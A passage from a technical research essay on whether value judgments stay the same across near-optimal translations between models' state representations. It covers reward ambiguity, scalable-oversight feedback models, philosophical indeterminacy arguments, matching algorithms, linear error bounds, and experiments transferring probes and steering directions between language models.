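Even this may not be enough, because most losses are averages over data. Two translations that differ by 0.01 on average can still differ by 10 at a state that makes up a thousandth of the data. We might therefore be able to prove that all good translations agree on a preference between two everyday situations, but not on one that involves a rare accident.

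Symmetry also makes the simple bound too weak to use, because a mirrored translation has the same loss as the original but may be as far away as the corridor is long, which makes δ large. Combining the two conditions helps. Suppose every near-optimal translation is within δ of some α∘φ, where α is an automorphism. The same argument then shows that A beats B under all of them if A's smallest margin over B, across all the automorphisms, exceeds 2Kδ. In the five-cell example, cell 1 beats cell 2 by 1 point in either direction, so that preference also holds under small errors in fit, provided 2Kδ is below 1.

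### Which data settle which verdicts?

A guarantee is also possible without distances, by comparing the information in a data source with the information that an application needs. Skalse and colleagues' condition for harmless ambiguity in learned rewards is part of this more general framework, which also works for translations.

The invariance partition of a function f on reward functions groups together the rewards for which f gives the same result. If f represents a data source, the groups describe its ambiguity, because rewards in the same group produce the same data. If f represents an application, such as computing the best policy, the groups describe its ambiguity tolerance, because any reward in the same group as the true one gives the same result. Skalse and colleagues write f ≤ g if every group of f lies inside a single group of g. An application g can tolerate the ambiguity of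 a data source f exactly when f ≤ g.

This applies to value transfer with translations in place of rewards. Let f(φ) be everything that φ and its map back predict about the fitting data, and let g(φ) be the verdict V(φ). Then f ≤ g means that translations with the same predictions always give the same verdict. Exact symmetry is a special case, since φ and α∘φ make the same predictions if the map back undoes α.

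The two problems do not match exactly. The condition f ≤ g is too weak because near-optimal translations do not make identical predictions, and closeness does not sort them into groups. Translation A may be close to B, and B close to C, without A being close to C. The condition is also too strong, because it requires agreement within every group, including groups of translations that fit badly, while the test needs agreement only within the near-optimal set.

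The framework is still useful for choosing what data to collect. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone if neither is at least as informative as the other in this sense. For example, the two corridors of five cells with unmatched names have 120 one-to-one matchings. Knowing which cells are next to each other narrows them to two. Knowing only that a particular new cell is the old left end leaves 24, and combining the two facts leaves one.

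Both matchings that preserve the order of neighbours already send the middle cell to the middle cell, so a label there would rule out neither. To break a symmetry, a label has to be on a state that the symmetry moves. The theorem guarantees that combining sources separates some candidates that no single source separates, but these may not be the candidates in dispute.

### When the dynamics change

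An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Skalse and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

Suppose that in training an action leads to a safe landing 90 per cent of the time and to a crash otherwise. The true rewards are 10 for a landing and −40 for a crash, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Many kinds of data depend only on this expected reward, so any rewards x for landing and y for crashing fit equally well if 0.9x + 0.1y = 5. In the new environment, the action is equally likely to lead to a landing or a crash, so its true expected reward is −15. But the learner could have learned x = −18.75 and y = 218.75. These values fit the training data perfectly and give an expected reward of 100 in the new environment, so the learner would strongly favour an action it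 should avoid.

The number 100 was arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any target values, there is a reward that fits the training environment perfectly and has those values as its expected rewards wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The old and new probabilities each give a linear equation for the rewards, and both equations can hold at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The result applies to every data source that can be computed from the expected returns of actions, including demonstrations by an optimal expert.

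If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be redistributed between landing and crashing, because the expected reward is then the reward itself. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction is often just a convenience when someone writes down a task, since extra states can record what happened. It is a real assumption when learning from data, because the data may not include those extra states.

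A value function defined on states alone, like de Blanc's U, also rules out this kind of redistribution. But if the old values came from a reward learned on transitions, they were ambiguous before any translation. The test would not detect that ambiguity, because it holds U fixed while φ varies. To detect it, an analyst would have to repeat the test with other value functions that fit the original data.

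### Assuming that values respect a symmetry

An analyst who knows U can check the orbit condition directly. If values must be inferred from human feedback, the analyst can assume the condition instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows what follows from this assumption.

In their model, a person sees only part of what an AI system does. From that, the person forms a belief about how strongly certain features are present, and gives a score that adds up the believed features, each weighted by how much the person likes it. The aim is to recover the score that the person would give to the actual behaviour. Lang and Forré show that the remaining ambiguity is

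Λ(ker(E) ∩ 𝒱)

Here 𝒱 is the set of feature weights the analyst considers possible. The kernel of E, ker(E), contains the weights that produce zero feedback on everything the person sees, and Λ turns weights into scores for actual behaviour. The ambiguity therefore consists of changes in value that no feedback could reveal. If no such changes exist, Lang and Forré call the model complete.

One of their examples is a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. A person watching from below wants the hand to press when it is over the button, but cannot tell the upper row from the lower. Suppose there is also a reward of 1 for pressing in one arrangement of hand and button, and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. These rewards cancel in every piece of feedback, because the two arrangements look the same from below and are equally likely. The person's feedback therefore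 cannot rule this reward out, even though the reward changes the value of what the hand actually does.

If arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other must have the same reward, the cancelling reward is impossible. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity then disappears, provided that only pressing can earn a reward, which they assume throughout the example.

The assumption amounts to imposing the orbit condition, and the result is reliable only if the assumption is true. Suppose the person valued pressing the button at 1 in the upper row and 0 in the lower row. The feedback would be the same as if both were worth 0.5, so the method would infer 0.5 for both and find a perfect fit.

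Extra data can also remove the ambiguity, without the assumption. In another of their examples, a person rates blocks of code without recognising any of the security vulnerabilities in them, so the feedback is consistent with a value function that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one block whose vulnerability the person does recognise rules this out, even though the person still misses the vulnerability in another block.

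All of this requires knowing the person's features, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré define a weaker relation called covering. A richer model covers the person's model if it can reproduce every combination of true scores and feedback that the person's model allows. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the person's model. But if the covering model is complete, the feedback determines the true scores, and the analyst doesn't need to know the person's features.

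Lang and Forré also prove that covering holds whenever some linear map turns the richer model's features, both actual and believed, into the person's. Such a map is a translation from a new ontology to an old one. There may be many, but the method only requires that one exists and never uses it. This is perhaps the strongest sense in which ambiguity about translations can be harmless. The result is so far theoretical. They suggest that the internal features of large pretrained models might provide a covering model, but leave the experiments to future work.

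### Does "harmless" carry over from philosophy?

Philosophers have long studied rival interpretations that fit the same evidence. Some have concluded that the rivalry is harmless, but their reasons only partly apply to values.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that physics can reveal only the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this amounts to almost no knowledge. On Newman's definition, two systems have the same structure if their members correspond one to one and a relation holds in one system exactly when the matching relation holds in the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other. But if nobody specifies the relation, any collection with the right number of members can have a given structure, because some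 set of pairs of its members will always produce it. If we knew only that the world has a certain structure under some relation, we would therefore know only how many things it contains.

The same problem arises if an analyst fits a translation by structure without saying which relations count. If "next to" can mean any set of pairs of cells in the new corridor, all 120 matchings of five cells are perfect, and only a constant value function satisfies the orbit condition. If the analyst specifies which cells are neighbours, two matchings remain, and also matching the names of the moves leaves one. Newman argues more generally that the only important statements about structure are those about a definite, given relation.

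W. V. Quine raised a similar problem for language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour, and argued that rival translation manuals could fit all of that behaviour and still conflict. A word that speakers use when a rabbit runs past might refer to rabbits, or to undetached parts of rabbits. For Quine, and for Donald Davidson after him, there is no fact about what such words refer to. Nimtz (2005) stresses that this is not a claim about the limits of knowledge.

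Value transfer is different in this respect. More data can settle an ambiguity that comes from missing data. Even when two models share a perfect symmetry, so that no data about the models can help, there may still be a fact about which end of the corridor the designers wanted, and one could ask them.

Davidson compared indeterminacy of meaning to the choice of a temperature scale. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody thinks this makes temperature unclear. He made the same point about values. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do too, since multiplying by 15 and subtracting 32 turns the first list into the second.

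In measurement theory, a statement about numbers is meaningful if every admissible change of scale preserves its truth. "20 degrees Celsius is warmer than 10" is meaningful because it stays true when the temperatures are converted to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. "20 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 10" is not meaningful, since 68 is not twice 50. The proposed test has almost the same form, with translations in place of scales and verdicts in place of statements.

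A change of scale acts on the numbers that U outputs, and it preserves every ranking if it multiplies them by a positive number and adds a constant. But a change of translation acts on the states that U takes as input, and it can reverse a ranking. Davidson's comparison therefore shows that the choice among such scales is harmless, but not that the choice of translation is.

Some verdicts depend on the scale of the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between lotteries over possible courses of events never determine this scale, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves those preferences unchanged. But if a monitor flags any event with a reward below −10, multiplying all rewards by 10 can change what it flags. A fixed harm threshold is therefore not meaningful, in the measurement-theory sense, for values learned from preferences alone, so someone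 has to fix the scale before the test begins.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, best known from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), comes closest to the problem of translation. Given any permutation of the objects in the world, we can reinterpret every name to refer to the permuted object and every predicate to apply to the permuted objects, and every sentence will keep its truth value. For example, if the permutation maps London to Sydney, then "Londres" refers to Sydney, and "is in England" applies to whatever the things in England are mapped to. That includes Sydney, so "Londres is in England" is still true.

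Davidson accepted that no evidence favours London over Sydney. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains that Davidson could accept this because he saw reference as a theoretical construct whose only purpose is to help state when sentences are true. But Williams (2008), in *Permutations and foster problems*, finds it far from clear that permutation arguments succeed in the kind of semantics Davidson favoured.

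Suppose that they do succeed. The permutation is harmless because everything is reinterpreted together. The equivalent for values would be to permute the translation and the value function at once:

(U∘α⁻¹)∘(α∘φ) = U∘φ

In Putnam's argument, the two permutations cancel, so no verdict changes. But value transfer holds U fixed, because its designers wrote U before anyone fitted a translation. Replacing φ with α∘φ then gives U∘α∘φ, where α does not cancel, and this equals U∘φ for every automorphism α only if U is constant on orbits. Putnam's reinterpretation also leaves what a speaker says and does unchanged, whereas reversing an agent's translation makes it walk to the other end of the corridor.

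Permuting U along with the translation still requires someone to decide which translation goes with U as written. A defender of the analogy could argue for permuting both because, if only structure identifies the old states, "right end" could refer to either end. But permuting both preserves U∘φ if the analyst first paired U with φ, and U∘α∘φ if the analyst started with α∘φ instead.

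## How can the near-optimal translations be found?

When no proof shows whether all near-optimal translations give the same verdict, researchers have to search for ones that give different verdicts. The easiest way is to repeat the training from different random starts and compare the results. A stronger search trains a translation to give a different verdict while staying near-optimal. If the translation and the value function are both linear, no search is needed because a formula gives the full range of scores.

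### Random restarts

Gromov-Wasserstein matching aligns two sets of points, such as the states of two models, using only the distances inside each set. It needs no paired examples, and it shows why the starting point of a search matters. Let Dᵢⱼ be the distance between points i and j in the first set, D′ₖₗ the distance between points k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ the share of point i that the matching assigns to point k. As Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the method looks for the matching Γ that minimises

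Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² · Γᵢₖ · Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i goes to k and j goes to l, the term compares the distance from i to j with the distance from k to l. The total is zero when the matching preserves every distance.

The product of the two Γs makes the problem hard, because the best partner for one point depends on the partners of all the others. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, note that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every problem as the sets grow. Most solvers therefore use a local search, like the hill-climbing that de Blanc used for the corridor.

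A nearly symmetric shape can mislead a solver that swaps the partners of two points at a time and keeps only swaps that reduce the error. Suppose it matches four points on a line, at 0, 1, 3 and 4.1, with a copy of themselves, and the error is the sum of squared differences between matched distances, counting each pair of points once. The correct matching has an error of 0, and the reversed matching, which sends 0 to 4.1, 1 to 3, 3 to 1 and 4.1 to 0, has an error of only 0.04. To get from the reversed matching to the correct one, the solver has to swap the partners of the two outer points and those of the two inner points. Either swap alone raises the error to about 16, and every other single swap raises it to at least 4.4, so a solver that reaches the reversed matching will stay there.

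Ryner, Kronqvist and Karlsson (2023), in *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds*, compared virus particles that are nearly round and look almost the same after several rotations. Local search stopped at matchings far from the best. Groups based on the resulting distances agreed less well with an expert's classification than groups based on exact distances.

A reversed matching is an error for that purpose, but it may be the most useful thing a search can find for the proposed test. With ε at 0.05, the reversed matching of the four points belongs to the near-optimal set, and if the goal is to stand at the left end, it reverses the verdict. A perfect solver that returned only the best matching would miss it. But a run that stopped at a cost of 4 would have failed to find a near-optimal matching, so its verdict would not be evidence of ambiguity.

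The analyst should therefore record the final loss of every run, drop the runs above L\* + ε, and compare verdicts among the rest. However, L\* is usually unknown. The lowest loss found so far may be above it but never below it, so the cut-off may be too high. A later run with a lower loss can then rule out a translation that had seemed near-optimal.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, measured how much the random start affects the accuracy of a neural network that translates between models. Their system, vec2vec, learns without paired examples to translate text embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to represent the meaning of a passage, from one model's space to another's. They trained 15 translators between two related embedding models, each for 10 passes through the data, and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of translated vectors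 that lie closer to the correct embedding than to any other candidate. Fourteen reached 80 per cent and the other reached 72 per cent. Between two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 reached 80 per cent.

The other 12 runs are not necessarily rival translations, because top-1 accuracy is not the fit loss. Computing accuracy requires paired embeddings, which the training does not use. Jha and colleagues give no final losses for these runs. They point to the instability of adversarial training, in which the translator competes with a second network that learns to recognise its output, and in their main experiments they keep the best of several starts. Most of the 12 runs probably failed or needed more time. But if any of them combined a low fit loss with low accuracy, it would be a true rival, and an analyst without paired data could not tell it from a success. The successful runs may also disagree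 with each other, since two translators that are each right about 80 per cent of passages may differ on up to 40 per cent.

Some matching problems are easier. Kawakita and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 judgments of how similar 93 colours are. They ran 500 optimisations with random starts and different amounts of smoothing, and kept the solution with the lowest loss, which matched 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly. Other low-loss solutions also tended to have high matching rates, which suggests that the good solutions largely agreed.

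No single number of restarts is enough for every problem. Ryner and colleagues counted how many random starts a local solver needed to come within a millionth of the lowest possible objective value. For flat sets of 100 points, it needed between 4 and 205. For 400 points, only three of five attempts succeeded within 1,000 starts. They could count these successes only because they had found the true optimum by another method. In ordinary use, a local solver's output doesn't show whether it has reached the optimum, let alone whether it has found every near-optimal translation.

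### Training a translation to disagree

*Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (Benaim, Galanti and Wolf, 2017) presents a three-step method for estimating how wrong an image translation is when there are no correct answers to compare it with.

1. Train a mapping G₁ so that its outputs have the same distribution as real images of the target kind.
2. Train a second mapping G₂ to do the same while differing from G₁ as much as possible.
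3. Take the average difference between their outputs as an estimate of G₁'s error.

In step 2, G₂ minimises

disc(G₂) − λ · R(G₁, G₂)

Here disc(G₂) measures how far the distribution of G₂'s outputs is from that of real images, R(G₁, G₂) is the average difference between the two mappings' outputs, and λ is the weight on this difference. Benaim and colleagues required disc(G₂) to be at most 0.2. They set λ once for each dataset, using the largest value that met this requirement.

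The reasoning relies on the triangle inequality. Let y be the correct mapping, and suppose that some well-fitting mapping G is close to it. The distance from G₁ to y is at most the distance from G₁ to G plus the distance from G to y. Since G fits well, it can't be further from G₁ than the most different well-fitting mapping is. This gives

R(G₁, y) ≤ max R(G₁, G₂) + min R(G, y)

where G₂ and G range over all mappings that fit well enough. The last term depends on the unknown y. In a later paper, Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, they acknowledge that they had to assume it was small, and they replace it with a measure of fit that can be estimated.

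Tests of the method covered five image datasets and two translation systems, DiscoGAN and DistanceGAN, both of which learn without paired images. The disagreement between G₁ and G₂ correlated with the true error. Over the course of training, the correlation ranged from 0.48 to 1.00, depending on the dataset and system. It ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 across networks with different numbers of layers, and from 0.51 to 0.98 across individual images.

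The training losses usually tracked the true error much less closely than the disagreement did. When DiscoGAN learned to turn photographs of shoes into outlines, the true error had a correlation of 1.00 with the disagreement, but only −0.15 and −0.28 with the two losses that measure how realistic the outputs are. For photographs of building façades, however, one of DiscoGAN's round-trip losses had a higher correlation with the true error than the disagreement did, at 0.92 against 0.85.

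The façades also produced the lowest correlation, 0.48, using DistanceGAN. Benaim and colleagues describe this dataset as inherently ambiguous because several simple mappings all fit. G₂ can then learn a different legitimate mapping from G₁, so their disagreement stays large even if G₁ is accurate. That makes the disagreement a poor estimate of error, but the proposed test is meant to detect this kind of ambiguity.

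The inequality requires the largest possible disagreement, but training G₂ finds only a large one, so the computed value can be too low. A high correlation shows that the value ranks mappings well, but doesn't make it a guaranteed limit on their error.

To suit the test, this method must maximise disagreement in the verdict instead of in the image. Large differences between images may not affect the verdict, as with tumour size in the flipped brain scans. A tiny difference can change the verdict if a score is close to a threshold, as with the corridor's middle cell.

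Suppose that a first translation φ₁ ranks A above B. The second translation φ₂ should then minimise

L(φ₂) + λ · [U(φ₂(A)) − U(φ₂(B))]

The bracket is the margin by which A beats B. If it becomes negative while L(φ₂) is still at most L\* + ε, the search has found a conflict. For a harm flag, the bracket is the harm score if φ₁ raises the flag and its negative otherwise. The formula uses scores because a verdict changes in a single jump, so it provides no useful gradient for training. As in the original method, the analyst raises λ until the loss reaches the tolerance.

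This search can look for a separate φ₂ for each case, which estimates the ambiguity, or for a single φ₂ that reverses as many cases as possible, which estimates the discrepancy. Benaim and colleagues have both versions for images, one that trains a new G₂ for a single image and one that averages over a dataset.

When the search targets a single case, a flexible enough network can change its output for that one state while barely raising the loss, because the loss is an average. The search will then find a conflict in nearly every case. Requiring φ₂ to fit well on states similar to the one in question, and not only on average, guards against this.

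This search also takes a lot of computing time. Jha and colleagues needed one to seven days on a graphics processor (GPU) to train most of their translators fully, and they stopped each of the 30 runs in the seed test after two days. At two days a run, separate searches for 1,000 cases would take about five and a half years of GPU time. Starting each search from the trained φ₁ would be much faster, but the search would be more likely to end near φ₁ and miss distant rivals.

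A proof of invariance requires a lower bound on the loss, which a search of this kind can't provide however long it runs. Ryner and colleagues' solver could perhaps supply one for Gromov-Wasserstein matching. In each round it computes the loss of the best matching so far and a lower bound on the loss of any matching, and it stops when the two meet. One could add the condition that the matching must reverse the verdict. If a point's score is the average of the old values weighted by Γ, this condition is linear in Γ, so the same approach should still work.

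They did not try this, and their solver works only in low dimensions. It searches a space whose dimension is the product of the dimensions of the two sets, plus one. When both sets are two-dimensional, the search space has 5 dimensions, and the solver matched sets of 2,000 points in about eight minutes. When one set is two-dimensional and the other is three-dimensional, the search space has 7 dimensions, and matching sets of 500 points took more than two and a half hours. Most of the embeddings that vec2vec translates have 768 dimensions, so matching two sets of them would mean searching a space of 589,825 dimensions.

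### An exact answer for linear maps

Linear translations are simple enough that the near-optimal ones can be found without a search. The bound below follows from ordinary least-squares algebra alone and does not come from any of the works cited.

Let the vector h be a state of the new model and x the matching state of the old one, for example the two models' activations on the same sentence. A translation is a matrix M, chosen so that Mh is close to x. The fit loss is the average squared error:

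L(M) = average of ‖x − Mh‖²

The value function is U(x) = wᵀx, as in a linear probe, where the vector w is the direction in which value increases. The transferred value of h is then wᵀMh. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over the data, which measures how strongly the data vary in each direction.

Let M̂ be the translation with the lowest loss, and write any other translation as M̂ + Δ. The errors of M̂ are uncorrelated with h, since otherwise a change to M̂ would reduce them. The cross terms therefore vanish when we expand the square:

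L(M̂ + Δ) = L\* + tr(ΔΣΔᵀ)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The near-optimal set consists of all translations with tr(ΔΣΔᵀ) ≤ ε.

Moving from M̂ to M̂ + Δ changes the score of h by wᵀΔh, which we can write as

wᵀ · (ΔΣ^½) · (Σ^−½h)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the sizes of its three factors. The size of w is ‖w‖. The size of ΔΣ^½, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √tr(ΔΣΔᵀ), so it is at most √ε. The size of Σ^−½h is √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). Therefore

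|wᵀMh − wᵀM̂h| ≤ ‖w‖ · √(ε · hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The limit is exact, because one translation in the set reaches it:

Δ = √ε · w hᵀΣ⁻¹ / (‖w‖ · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h))

Using −Δ instead reaches the other end of the range.

Take a new model with two features, and let

Σ = diag(1, 0.01), ε = 0.01, ‖w‖ = 1, wᵀM̂ = (1, 0)

The best translation gives the first feature a weight of 1 in the score and ignores the second.

| State h | Score under M̂ | hᵀΣ⁻¹h | Range over the near-optimal set | ε at which the score can reach 0 |
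|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 100.25 | −0.50 to 1.50 | 0.0025 |

Both states have a score of 0.5, but only the first state's score has a settled sign. The second feature's typical size in the data is 0.1, so a value of 1 is ten times that. A translation could give this feature a weight of 1 or −1 in the score, and its loss would rise by only 1² × 0.01 = 0.01. The data therefore hardly constrain the weight that the second state's score depends on.

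For a preference between two states, the difference h₁ − h₂ replaces h. For example, the state (0.5, 1) can score anywhere from −0.50 to 1.50, and the state (0.3, 1) from −0.70 to 1.30. But their difference is (0.2, 0), so the uncertain weight cancels and the first state scores between 0.18 and 0.22 higher than the second under every translation in the set.

The formula also gives the lowest loss at which a verdict can change. If the verdict depends on whether the score is above a threshold t, a translation can reach the threshold once the tolerance is

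ε = (wᵀM̂h − t)² / (‖w‖² · hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The last column of the table shows this value for t = 0. The value is exact, so it can prove invariance as well as conflict. It also takes little computation, because the analyst inverts Σ once and each further case takes one matrix product. But the translation that moves one case furthest may not move the others, so the formula gives the ambiguity of a collection of cases but not its discrepancy.

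The formula still holds if the loss also includes a separate map back from x to h, because the best map back doesn't depend on M. It would not hold if the loss penalized the map back for failing to undo M, or if the value function were nonlinear. In the nonlinear case, one could still use the formula for small changes by replacing w with the value function's gradient at M̂h.

Sadeghi and Becker translated between language models using ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the loss of ρ times the sum of the squared entries of M. If the penalised loss defines the near-optimal set, the formula still holds with Σ + ρI in place of Σ, where I is the identity matrix. With ρ = 0.1, the score of (0.5, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and its range shrinks to 0.15 to 0.76. The data have not changed, so the sign now looks settled only because of the penalty.

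This matters most when some feature never varies in the data. Σ then has no inverse, and without a penalty, a state that differs along that feature can have any score. With a penalty, the range of possible scores is finite, but its width depends on ρ. An analyst who fits the translation by ridge regression should therefore also compute the range without the penalty, to see which verdicts the data support on their own.

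### How large should the tolerance be?

Researchers often choose ε by convention, such as the usual 1 to 3 per cent for Rashomon sets or the 0.2 that Benaim and colleagues used for all five of their datasets. These values aren't based on how well the data can tell two translations apart.

Sampling error offers a better guide. In the linear case, let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the score, and n the number of paired examples. If σ is the same for every state, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a score extends by

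1.96 · σ · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h / n)

on either side. This has the same form as the bound, and the two are equal when

ε = 3.84 · σ² / (n · ‖w‖²)

With σ and ‖w‖ both equal to 1 and n = 400, ε is 0.0096, so the example's tolerance of 0.01 is about right. 400 examples don't provide enough precision to justify a smaller one.

With 40,000 examples, the same rule would give an ε of about 0.0001, and the score of (0.5, 1) would lie between 0.40 and 0.60. That range determines the score's sign only if the translation is still linear when the second feature is ten times its usual size, which the data can't confirm. So ε should be at least as large as sampling error implies, and larger if the cases to be judged differ from the data used to fit the translation.

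Neural networks have no such formula. One option is to compare two translations on fresh data and treat them as tied if their losses differ by no more than about two standard errors. A network also may not improve steadily with more data. Jha and colleagues found that vec2vec's top-1 accuracy in one direction between two embedding models was 1 per cent after training on 10,000 embeddings from the source model, 81 per cent with 50,000, and 92 per cent with a million.

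Whatever ε is chosen, reporting the smallest value at which each verdict flips helps readers who prefer a different tolerance see which verdicts would survive. In the linear example, the sign of the first state flips at 1, about a hundred times the tolerance that sampling error suggests for 400 examples. The sign of the second flips at 0.0025, about a quarter of that tolerance.

The choice of loss can matter more than the tolerance ε. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with a matching method that outputs an average of many candidate embeddings. For one pair of models, the average cosine similarity to the correct embedding (1 means the same direction) was 0.75 for vec2vec and 0.70 for the matching method, but top-1 accuracy was 91 per cent for vec2vec and 0 for the matching method. If the loss were based on cosine similarity, an ε of 0.05 would admit a translation that almost never identifies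 the right text.

Some losses can't separate good translations from bad ones. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Balestriero and LeCun about models trained separately on two kinds of data, such as images and text. Under certain conditions, the two models learn the same representation except for a rotation. Paired examples determine the rotation, but the means and covariances of unpaired data do not. If the vectors in each model have a mean of zero and vary equally in every direction, rotating them changes neither statistic, so a loss based only on these statistics is the same for every rotation. For any linear score, some rotation reverses its sign, so with this loss no such sign is invariant, however small ε is.

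The class of maps also matters. Galanti and colleagues argue that unpaired image translation succeeds because choosing the simplest mapping that fits removes the ambiguity. An example in their earlier paper shows that some ambiguity can remain. Points lie evenly along a diagonal line centred on zero, and a mapping has to spread them evenly over an L-shape with two equal arms. Infinitely many mappings do this perfectly, but a network with a single layer of two units can represent only two of them. One sends the upper half of the line to the horizontal arm and the lower half to the vertical arm, and the other does the reverse.

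If the value of a point depends on which arm it is on, these two mappings lead to opposite judgments. If it depends on the distance from the corner, they lead to the same judgment, because both send the middle of the line to the corner and its ends to the tips of the arms. A larger network could also come close to a mapping that reverses one half of the line, sending the part nearest the middle to a tip and the outer end to the corner. The judgment based on distance would then flip too, with the same data, loss and ε.

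## What do experiments show about how often verdicts change?

No published experiment has counted how often a value judgment changes across a set of near-optimal translations between AI systems. The closest experiments transfer a probe or a steering direction from one language model to another and measure how well it works on average. Studies of reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them, do count changed choices, but they vary the value function and don't translate between models.

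### What an average says about single cases

Most of the transfer experiments report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Each comparison is a verdict of the form "A ranks above B", so AUROC is the probe's accuracy on these verdicts.

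This makes it possible to work out limits on disagreement from averages alone. If two translations give AUROCs of a and b, and d is the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders, then, ignoring tied scores,

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The lower limit holds because any gap in accuracy must come from pairs that the two translations order differently. The upper limit holds because exactly one translation is wrong on each such pair, so d cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two translations that are both 90% accurate could therefore disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs to a fifth of them.

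### Two translations of the same probe

Sadeghi and Becker ran the experiment closest to the proposed test. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three language models from different companies. For each ordered pair of models, they fitted a ridge regression map on 12,800 neutral texts and used it to transfer two probes from one model to the other. One probe separated true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the other separated positive from negative Yelp reviews.

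In all 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the carried probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a second kind of map on the same neutral text. This orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the activations, but it can't stretch some directions more than others. The control puts two translations through the same judgment:

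| Probe from → used in | Truthfulness, ridge | Truthfulness, orthogonal | Sentiment, ridge | Sentiment, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81% | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89% | 89% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 90% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91% | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The choice of map changes the average for truthfulness by at most 2 percentage points, but it matters a great deal for sentiment when the receiving model is Gemma. The LLaMA → Gemma row is the most informative because the same two maps are used for both probes. They do equally well on truthfulness, but on sentiment one keeps 86 per cent and the other 57. Whether the choice of translation matters therefore depends on the concept, just as it depended on the goal in the corridor.

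Gemma's own sentiment probe has an AUROC of about 0.98, so the two shares correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.77. By the limits above, the two maps must order between 14 and 32 per cent of review pairs differently. For truthfulness, both maps give an AUROC of about 0.92, so they could order anywhere from 0 to 17 per cent of pairs differently, even though their averages in the table are equal.

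This still does not carry out the test, because the published fit figures cover only the ridge maps. An orthogonal map is a restricted kind of linear map, so its squared error on the text used for fitting cannot be lower than the best linear map's, and it may be much higher. If it is much higher, the orthogonal map is outside the near-optimal set, and the sentiment result shows only that a worse translation can give worse verdicts. Reporting the orthogonal map's error would show whether the map belongs in the set. Even if it does, two maps are a very small sample of that set.

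### Reading a concept and acting on it

A probe only detects a concept, whereas a steering direction is a vector added to a model's activations to change what the model does, for instance to make its text more positive. Sadeghi and Becker steered with the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

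The carried steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the carried probe kept a larger share of its performance than the steering direction did. But AUROC can understate a probe's loss because it has a ceiling. A probe that falls from 0.98 to 0.91 keeps 86 per cent of its AUROC above chance, but the gap between its scores for the two classes, measured in standard deviations, shrinks by about a third. Measured by that gap, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their performance and did better than the steering directions in 9 combinations instead of 11. By the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, 9 of the 12 combinations are inconclusive. They also note that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps and not from any difference between the models.

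They did not steer with the orthogonal map, so nobody knows whether a second translation would have changed what the model did. The weaker steering gives some reason to test this. A translation that is good enough for a monitor to read the model's state may not be good enough for choosing or changing actions.

Two directions that look very different can also have similar effects. Sadeghi and Becker mapped the sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma. The mapped directions had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, where 0 means no relation, and were no closer to it than directions computed from shuffled labels. Yet they produced 72 and 70 per cent of its steering effect. Someone who compared only the vectors would have expected them to fail completely, which supports comparing translations by their verdicts, as the test does, instead of by how far apart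 they are.

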